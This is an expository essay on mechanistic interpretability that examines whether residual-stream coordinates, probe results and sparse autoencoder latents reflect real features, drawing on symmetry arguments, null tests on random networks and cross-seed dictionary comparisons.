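Call the stream *x*, a reading matrix *W* and a writing matrix *V*. Choose an orthogonal matrix *R*, which turns or mirrors the space without changing any length or angle. Its transpose *R*ᵀ reverses the turn. Now replace *x* with *Rx*, every *W* with *WR*ᵀ and every *V* with *RV*. A layer then reads

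(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rx*) = *Wx*

as before, so it computes the same result *h*. When it writes, the stream becomes

*Rx* + *RVh* = *R*(*x* + *Vh*)

which is the original network's new stream, turned by *R*. The next layer is in the same position, and so on up to the output matrix, which reads the stream like any other reading matrix and gives the same scores.

Normalisation complicates this. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root mean square before a layer reads it. Rotation doesn't affect this division, because the root mean square depends only on the stream's length. But the model then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this step does depend on the axes. Multiplying the gains into the reading matrix before rotating removes this dependence without changing any output.

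Suppose the stream is (1, 7), whose root mean square is 5. The gains are 1 and 2, and a neuron applies weights (2, 0.5) to the result. Folding the gains into these weights gives (2, 1). Let *R* rotate every vector by about 53 degrees, sending (*a*, *b*) to (0.6*a* − 0.8*b*, 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*).

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (1, 7) | (−5, 5) |
| After normalisation | (0.2, 1.4) | (−1, 1) |
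| Neuron's reading weights | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Neuron's value | 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8 | −0.4 + 2.2 = 1.8 |
| Direction the neuron writes | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| New stream | (10, 7) | (0.4, 12.2) |

Rotating (10, 7) by *R* gives (0.4, 12.2), so the two networks' vectors still differ only by the rotation. If we had left the gains in place and rotated only the weights, the neuron's value would have been 3 instead of 1.8. The neuron writes only to the first coordinate in the original network but to both in the rotated one. A label for the first coordinate based on what this neuron writes there would no longer fit, although the network behaves the same.

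Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, write out the derivation for a whole transformer without gains. They stress that the same *R* has to apply to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, considers the case where the gains stay in place. If the gains differ between coordinates, as they did in all five public models Sweeney checked, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Even then, coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes exactly the same function.

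### Where the symmetry stops

Inside a layer, neurons apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and this breaks the symmetry. Suppose two neurons receive (3, −4) for one input and (−1, −7) for another. A ReLU turns these into (3, 0) and (0, 0), so the inputs remain distinct. If we apply *R* before the ReLU, the values become (5, 0) and (5, −5). The ReLU then turns both into (5, 0), so no later layer can recover the difference.

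The attention part of a layer, which moves information between tokens, allows more changes of coordinates than the neurons do. It takes weighted averages of lists of numbers, and rotating the lists rotates their average in the same way. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this to rotate the lists and absorb the rotation into the weights, but notes that the same can't fully be done for the neurons.

Researchers say a network has a privileged basis when its architecture or training makes some axes special. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares this to computer memory. Processors operate on bytes, so programs tend to keep related information in one byte. Activation functions similarly encourage networks to align features with neurons.

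Early evidence was mixed. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most excited single neurons in image classifiers, and at those that scored highest along random directions. The images for each neuron or direction seemed to share a recognisable theme, and they concluded that single neurons weren't special. In 2017 Bau and colleagues, instead of judging by eye, counted how many units matched concepts in a large set of labelled images. When they rotated a layer, the count fell sharply, although the rotated layer contained the same information.

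Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network could adapt to a rotation. They randomly rotated the inputs to the nonlinearity in one layer of an image classifier, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to each following layer in turn. Accuracy dropped about as much as if they had never trained the frozen layers.

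So the neuron axes matter, but networks don't all learn the same ones. Brown and colleagues also paired the neurons of two separately trained networks as well as they could. At all but the narrowest widths, the paired neurons were less correlated than paired neurons in two untrained networks. Starting both networks with the same two frozen blocks of layers raised the correlation considerably.

The curve detectors are neurons of this kind, so the rotational symmetry of the residual stream doesn't cast doubt on claims about them, though it does for claims about single coordinates of the stream.

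### From symmetry to reality

Suppose everything in the universe moved 10 kilometres an hour faster in the same direction. Under Newton's laws, every distance, orbit and collision would stay the same. Many physicists and philosophers conclude that only relative velocities are real. *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion* (Dasgupta 2016) states the general rule that if a quantity changes under a symmetry of laws that we have reason to think are true and complete, we have some reason to think the quantity isn't real.

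A transformer seems to fit this pattern. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, compares a transformer's interchangeable sets of weights to gauge invariance, a redundancy in how physicists describe the fundamental forces. Rotating the stream changes the value of coordinate 17 without changing the network's function. By Dasgupta's rule, we should doubt that "coordinate 17 stands for Arabic script" describes the network itself rather than our way of writing it down.

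The reasons behind the rule apply less well to neural networks. Dasgupta justifies the rule by appealing to what we can detect, and while no experiment can detect absolute velocity, anyone can print the value of coordinate 17. Read and Møller-Nielsen, in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, also worry that on accounts of this type, symmetry plays no role in working out what is real.

Baker (2022), in *The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference*, gives a justification that suits networks better. Baker argues that quantities that change under a symmetry have no effect on those that don't, and that a good theory shouldn't posit things that have no effects. In a trained transformer, the choice of axes for the residual stream has no effect on any neuron's value or on any output.

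The argument also needs a limit on which changes count as symmetries. If every change that preserved the outputs counted, we could replace the network with a lookup table and conclude that nothing inside the network was real. Rotation is a much milder change because it keeps every neuron's value and every step of the computation, and alters only the numbers that describe the residual stream.

### Directions turn with the network

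A realist about directions can accept all this, because a direction in the stream rotates with everything else. Take a latent whose encoder weights are (0.6, 0.8). On the original stream (1, 7), its value is 0.6 + 5.6 = 6.2. Rotation changes the weights to (−0.28, 0.96) and the stream to (−5, 5), so the latent's value is still 1.4 + 4.8 = 6.2. The latent's overlap with the neuron's reading weights also stays the same, at 2.

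The same goes for a whole dictionary. Rotating its directions along with the activations changes neither the reconstruction error, which is a length, nor the sparsity penalty, which depends only on the latents' values. Sweeney tested this on weights instead of latents. With a small add-on, Qwen2.5-1.5B classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5% accuracy. Sweeney then reordered the model's coordinates and flipped some of their signs. When Sweeney made the same changes to the add-on, accuracy was 94.4%. When Sweeney reordered the add-on but didn't flip the signs, accuracy fell to 52.3%, no better than the model without the add-on.

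The list of numbers that specifies a direction is therefore like an absolute velocity, and the direction's relations to the weights and activations are like relative velocities. "The direction that this neuron reads" refers to the same direction in every set of coordinates. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes describing transformers entirely through such relations, an approach that should appeal to structural realists.

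A model's output matrix gives each token a direction, and the residual stream's alignment with that direction sets the token's score. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) used the direction of the token a model was about to predict as a reference point in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Disrupting the group of high-variance directions closest to it changed the output immediately, while disrupting the next group changed the output only some tokens later. Because the output matrix defines the reference direction, a rotation of the coordinates would rotate that direction and both groups together.

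But a random direction also passes this test, because it rotates with the network and keeps its relations to the weights. We therefore can't use symmetry to identify which directions are features. Symmetry rules out a naive form of realism about coordinates, but leaves open whether two dictionaries trained in the same coordinates would contain the same features.

### Axes that training makes special

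Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times as large as those of the other coordinates. If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, no coordinate should stand out like this. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with extreme values.

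They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. If features point in random directions, each coordinate of an activation is the sum of small contributions from many features, so the coordinates should follow a bell curve. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

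Elhage and colleagues then ruled out several causes. The extreme values remained when the model used a version of normalisation with no preferred axes. Rotating the trained model and its weights barely changed its loss, so the finished model didn't depend on the axes. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3. The special axes therefore look like a side effect of training, and the model doesn't seem to need them.

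They mainly suspected Adam, the algorithm that most developers have used to adjust weights during training. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the weight affects the loss. Adam also divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). On its first step, Adam changes both by the same amount, in proportion to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by *R*, the gradient is (−1.4, 4.8) and Adam's step is in proportion to (−1, 1). Rotated back to the original coordinates, that step is in proportion to (0.2, 1.4) rather than (1, 1). Gradient descent's step, rotated back the same way, would still be in proportion to (3, 4).

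Elhage and colleagues couldn't prove that Adam was responsible. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two different optimizers. With Adam, kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With gradient descent and momentum, it stayed at the bell-curve value, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that Adam is the cause, at least in a small model.

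Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves more generally that gradient descent and a newer algorithm called Muon respect rotations, while Adam doesn't. The proof covers rotations inside pairs of matrices that a network multiplies together, not rotations of the residual stream. In one test, Singh started with two transformers that computed the same function but whose attention weights differed by a rotation. Under gradient descent, they continued to compute the same function. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of those weights differed by 56%.

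This limits Baker's argument. The axes don't affect a finished network's outputs, but if developers trained it with Adam, the axes helped determine which network they got. And a direction with extreme values remains unusual however we rotate the network afterwards. A realist can therefore call such a direction special, though being special doesn't make it a feature that represents anything. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models suggest that a network can work without special axes.

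### Are separately trained models rotations of each other?

If coordinates are arbitrary, two models trained from different random starting points might have the same features, but rotated. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that they do. McCann used nine versions of Pythia-70M that differ in their random starting points. An SAE trained on one version's activations reconstructed another's poorly, and in most layers it did worse than always guessing the average. After McCann rotated the activations to best match the two models on the same text, the SAE explained 85–99% of their variance. By a standard measure, the average distance between these rotations and no rotation was 31.99, about the same as for random rotations in 512 dimensions, which average about 32.

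This result would support realism, but it comes from a single independent researcher and from models with at most 71 million parameters. One of its numbers is also hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. On average, a latent's best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93, where 1 means the same direction. If the dictionaries were randomly rotated relative to each other, the best match would typically have a similarity of only about 0.16, given 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions.

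McCann's explanation is that the decoders line up while the encoders read from a rotated space. But a decoder has to rebuild the activations, so if the activations have rotated, its directions should have rotated too. Perhaps the SAEs began training from the same random directions and many latents barely moved. The match would then come from that shared starting point and would not be evidence about the language models. Repeating the comparison with different starting points for the SAEs would test this.

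The good reconstructions are also weaker evidence than they seem. In a smaller model that McCann trained to track nested brackets, an SAE explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. It explained 98–99% after rotation. So a rotation might restore reconstruction mostly by lining up correlations, even if the two models' features differed. A more direct test is whether each latent is active on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, but many latents still behaved differently.

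Gong and colleagues stress that an exact symmetry would also require a single rotation for the whole network. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each point in the network, which makes a good match easier to get. In the bracket model, the weights of different versions remained far apart even after a long search for the best alignment.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) lined up two separately trained models, each with 125 million parameters, by their output directions, which matched fairly well. Their concept directions in earlier layers were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. Oskin treats this as a free choice of coordinates, but if one model were a rotated copy of the other, lining up the outputs would have lined up the concepts too. The models therefore seem to differ in how their concepts relate to their outputs, which no change of coordinates can remove.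 This is a bigger problem for a realist who expects all models to share the same features than for one who makes claims about a single model.

Separately trained models may still have a few axes in common. Sweeney compared models from different training runs, including Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and found no way to reorder the coordinates and flip their signs that matched the models overall. But between 0.5% and 3.1% of coordinates matched consistently across prompts, and changing a matched coordinate had similar effects in both models. McCann's measurements average over all 512 dimensions, so they could miss a handful of shared axes.

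Developers may also be able to choose the axes. Oskin drew a set of axes at random before training, then penalized correlations between the activations' coordinates along them during training. Seven of eight models trained successfully, and their coordinates were much less correlated along the chosen axes than along others. These models did about as well as ordinary ones on two language benchmarks and slightly worse at predicting text. The penalty doesn't give any axis a meaning, since coordinates can be uncorrelated without standing for separate concepts. But if developers could also train a model to keep one known concept on each axis, a claim about coordinate 17 would describe something that training had put there.

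## Do the methods report features that are not there?

A direction's apparent meaning can come from the method that found it, even if the direction keeps all its relations to the network's weights. The dead salmon in the brain scanner is a well-known example of this kind of error. Researchers can check for it with a null test, in which they apply their method to something that lacks the structure they are looking for. If the method finds the structure anyway, the same finding in a real network is weak evidence.

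### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe can detect a property that the network never computes, because the probe can compute it itself. Suppose two neurons record whether a text is in French (*x*) and whether it is a question (*y*), as 1 or 0, and later layers use each fact separately. A researcher trains a probe to detect texts for which exactly one of the two is true. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can get at most three of them right. A probe with a hidden layer can compute ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*), which is 1 when exactly one is true and 0 otherwise, so it scores 100%.

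Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

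| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the meaningless one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making words easier to identify.

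This also exposes a weakness in the measure, because a probe can memorise a word's tag only if the activation identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that gets its answers from the language model through a trained prompt. It scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, so researchers don't have to tune the probe's size to get a meaningful result.

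A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead it to the right answer when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled counterparts, with an average AUC gap of about 0.28 for one of the two language models tested and 0.26 for the other.

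The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Even if that is right, the network may not use the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered information that came with the word embeddings but that the model didn't use. Researchers have to intervene on the network to show that it uses a property.

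### Probing random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes a stricter null test for probes. Researchers train the same probe on many copies of the network with random weights and count how many of them do at least as well as the trained network. With 100 random copies, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / 101

so a result is significant at the usual 5% level if no more than four copies match it.

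Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The test measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. A word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech, and it survives a pass through random layers.

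The trained layers do add something in the paper's last example, which tests whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. A linear probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Passing those embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the gap between trained and random was far larger than chance would produce. So the model does learn some geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

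### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In a second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. In a third, they used the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave every token in the trained model a new random embedding each time it occurred.

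They trained SAEs on all of these and scored the automatically generated labels for 100 latents from each. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored somewhat lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one by their scores.

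The latents themselves were different. In a model with random weights, one latent was active on "Stark" in the names of the Starkville symphony orchestra, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. Another, in a model that had not yet been trained, was active on "trainers", whether the word referred to tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activity was spread across tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. In random models, latents remained limited to one or a few tokens.

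Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomizing parts of the dictionary. Their most successful baseline kept each latent's direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. Labels for its latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.5 for guessing. But this constraint still leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction that has turned 37 degrees can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting direction.

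Stricter baselines did worse on some measures. With completely fixed random directions, an SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal one. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder weights, which determine when each latent is active, only about 30% of latents had labels that scored above 0.7. Yet when a probe could use only the best latent for a concept, fixed random directions did as well as trained ones, with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck. If each of their 73,728 latents had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, about seven would.

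They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right. Trained dictionaries do reconstruct activations better than fully random ones. High interpretability scores and good single-latent probes are much weaker evidence that a dictionary captures what a network learned.

### Structure that comes from the text

One explanation for the results on random networks is that the text already has sparse structure, which random layers preserve. The three arrows for Arabic script, DNA and legal language show how. Suppose a layer with arbitrary weights doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. The arrows become

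A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 0.87), C = (−1, −0.87)

The matrix changes an activation with A at 1 and B at 0.4 from (0.8, 0.35) to (1.6, 0.35), which is still 1 times the new arrow for A plus 0.4 times the new arrow for B. The same holds for any matrix, because multiplying a sum of arrows gives the sum of the multiplied arrows. An SAE could therefore find three good latents in the output of a layer that has learned nothing.

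Random layers may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of data through a small random network, one with planted sparse features and one of plain Gaussian noise. Before the data went through the network, SAEs needed many more active latents to describe the noise than the sparse data. Afterwards the difference was small. Heap and colleagues don't decide which explanation matters more. Their control suggests that good labels require consistent words, since even a trained model produced almost no good labels without them.

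Whether the "Stark" latent is a false positive depends on the claim. It is one if the claim is that the network learned a feature for "Stark". But the network's activations do carry that information, and using the latent may well make a description shorter, so Dennett could count it as a real pattern. The claim that a direction exists also still holds. A modest realist claims further that the network uses the direction, and a label is not enough evidence for that.

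### Fake copies of latents

Researchers who search thousands of latents for a link to some concept will find many by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this by pairing every latent with a fake one, called a knockoff. The knockoffs must have the same averages and correlations as the real latents, so that swapping any latent with its knockoff would leave the statistics of the whole set unchanged. Researchers must also make the knockoffs without looking at the labels they want to predict.

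For a single latent with mean 0 and variance 1, the recipe might be to multiply its value by 0.05 and add random noise with variance 0.9975. The fake also has variance 1, but its correlation with the original is only 0.05. With many latents, the recipe also has to preserve the correlations between them.

Enkhbayar then trains a classifier on the real and fake latents together. Each latent gets a score *W*, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its fake's weight. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by some margin *t* is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones win by that margin. The method picks the smallest *t* for which

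(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

and keeps the latents that win by at least *t*. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless latents among those selected, to 10%.

The test used Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar examined the 512 latents with the highest average activity, out of 32,768 in the dictionary, and kept 129 (25%) of those 512. By the rule above, at most 11 latents can have lost to their fakes by the same margin, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

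Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a latent for Arabic script would also fail this test, simply because it has nothing to do with whether a reviewer liked a film. The 10% limit is also an average over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 are false. The recipe treats the latents as following a bell curve, though an SAE's latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the selected latents was zero on about 95% of inputs, while a fake made from a bell curve would almost never be zero. The two are easy to tell apart, so the 10% limit is at best approximate.

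"Real" here means that a latent helps to predict a label when the other latents are already available. This is useful to know, and nearly all an instrumentalist could want, but it is not evidence that the network learned the latent or uses it. Probes on random copies of BERT could predict sentiment better than chance, so some latents from a random network would probably pass this test too.

### Missed examples and duplicate latents

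A latent can also mislead by staying off when its label implies it should be on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 texts that activate a latent and asked a language model to write ten more like them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The prompt didn't include a label, so a bad label couldn't distort the result.

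They applied this to a dictionary with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with very good interpretability scores, 82 were active on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that had activated the latent. The true number of unreliable latents could be higher, because the method can't test rare latents or those that need a long context, and it excluded 79% of latents in dictionaries of this size.

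Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. One known cause is that a general latent, such as one for mathematics, may stay off when a more specific one for algebra is active, since the sparsity penalty is lower with one active latent than with two. The general latent then misses algebra because of how the SAE was trained, and the network may well still represent algebra as mathematics. A realist could also suppose that some of these latents track a narrower concept that people can't see in the examples. In either case, it would be unsafe to infer from an inactive "harmful requests" latent that a request is harmless.

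In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) worry about latents that seem to have one meaning but have several. For example, a latent might be active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, a label that mentions only Socrates would look perfect, because it correctly predicts that the latent is off on all 100 tokens.

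Zhang and Wang's own test avoids this by showing a language model one text with low activation, one with medium and one with high, and asking it to rank them using the label. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. They tested more than 600 SAEs and compared the quarter of latents that contribute most to the total activation with the rest. Average accuracy was 61.8% for these dominant latents and 64.1% for the others. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it clearly. It persisted when they changed the models that wrote and judged the labels, and a test on artificial data with known concepts gave a result in the same direction. But a ranking error can come from a poor label as well as from a latent with several meanings.

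Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, defined as latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They typically had 1.64 times as many as the average active latent. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "his" and "whose" had a similarity of 0.74. In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Adding either direction to the model's activations had similar effects on its output.

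If a feature is a direction, these two latents are close to being one feature that the SAE has split by context, but they are two features if a feature is whatever makes a latent active. This is another reason not to count a network's features by counting latents, even when every latent has a good label.

### What survives a null test

A null test has to destroy the structure that a claim is about and leave everything else unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options, including random weights, shuffled labels, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Rotation is a good null for claims about neurons, which is how Bau and colleagues used it, but it would be a poor one for a linear probe, since the probe can rotate its weights to match and do just as well.

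When a method gives equally good results on a suitable null, those results could have come from the method, the input or the architecture, so they don't support a claim about what the network learned. But the claim may still be true. A trained model needs information about the current word, and some of its layers may simply pass that information on. Later layers in such a model might depend on a latent for "Stark", even though a random network has an equally good one.

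Passing a null test also doesn't show that the network stores the candidate as a feature. In the toy layer with three arrows, the second neuron would easily beat shuffled labels at distinguishing DNA from legal language, yet it isn't one of the three features the layer stores. Any direction at a moderate angle to that neuron would pass too. An ambitious realist needs to compare the candidate with others that fit the network equally well, which a null test doesn't do.

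## Do independent decompositions agree?

Researchers can look for rival sets of directions that fit a network equally well by decomposing the same activations more than once. If the network has one correct set of features, any good method should find that set, whatever random numbers it starts from.

### Six directions or nine

The coloured shapes from *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* show how two dictionaries can fit the same activations. If the network has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes, all perpendicular and of length 1, a dictionary of those six directions reconstructs a red square using two latents, each with a value of 1. A dictionary of nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only one latent. That latent's value is about 1.41, because "red" plus "square" has length √2 and SAEs usually keep their decoder directions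 at length 1.

| Dictionary | Latents active | Sum of values | Penalty at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six directions | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Nine directions | 1 | 1.41 | 0.28 |

Both dictionaries have zero error, so the nine directions have the lower loss even though the network stores six. An ordinary encoder can also compute the nine latents. The "red square" direction has an overlap of 1.41 with a red square, 0.71 with a red circle or a blue square, and 0 with a blue circle. Doubling these numbers and subtracting 1.41 gives 1.41, 0 and −1.41. A ReLU then sets the negative value to zero.

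The penalty favours the combinations even when both dictionaries have the same number of latents. With two colours and two shapes, each has four, and a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models* derives the same ratio of 2 to √2 in favour of the combinations. A TopK dictionary has no penalty on values. If it can use two latents per object, it can reconstruct everything perfectly with either the six directions or the nine, so its loss doesn't favour either set.

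Probing won't settle which set of features the network uses. An essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that a linear probe could detect "red" even in a network with a separate neuron for each coloured shape, by adding up the activations of the neurons for red shapes.

The same arithmetic helps explain two common patterns in real dictionaries. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. The second pattern is feature absorption, as in the earlier case of a mathematics latent that stays off for algebra. The algebra latent's direction already includes mathematics, so one active latent again replaces two.

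### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on activations from Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose latent 1 in the first dictionary has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to latents A and B in the second, and latent 2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.2. Both are closest to A. Pairing A with latent 1 gives a total of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, while pairing A with latent 2 gives 0.85 + 0.8 = 1.65, so the algorithm pairs latent 2 with A and latent 1 with B.

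Paulo and Belrose paired the latents once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

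Many of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. So a single dictionary can miss latents that people would find understandable. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the mismatch, because absorption gets worse with longer training, while the overlap between seeds improves.

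In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) seem to have found better agreement in the same language model. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on its residual stream and chose the settings for each type of SAE that gave the most agreement. For TopK dictionaries, the average similarity between paired latents was 0.80. That average isn't directly comparable with the 42%, which is a share of latents above a threshold, but about 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58.

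Agreement also depended on how often a latent was active. The rarest group, active on fewer than three tokens per million, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. When Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of the labels in each pair, the pairs with the closest directions scored 8.3 out of 10 and the most distant scored 1.7. The similarity of two directions is therefore some evidence of whether they stand for the same concept.

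### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

With two dictionaries, we can't tell whether an unmatched latent is a fluke or just missing from one of them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared different types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent.

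| Type of SAE | Average latents active | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones, but didn't explain why. This may be partly because ReLU dictionaries leave more of the activations unexplained. That can't be the whole reason, because the second ReLU dictionary explains about as much variance as the smaller TopK one and has far fewer unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that TopK's fixed limit on how many latents can be active makes its dictionaries less stable. As the coloured shapes suggest, two dictionaries with the same error can have different ReLU penalties but may have the same TopK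 loss, in which case the starting weights would determine which one is learned.

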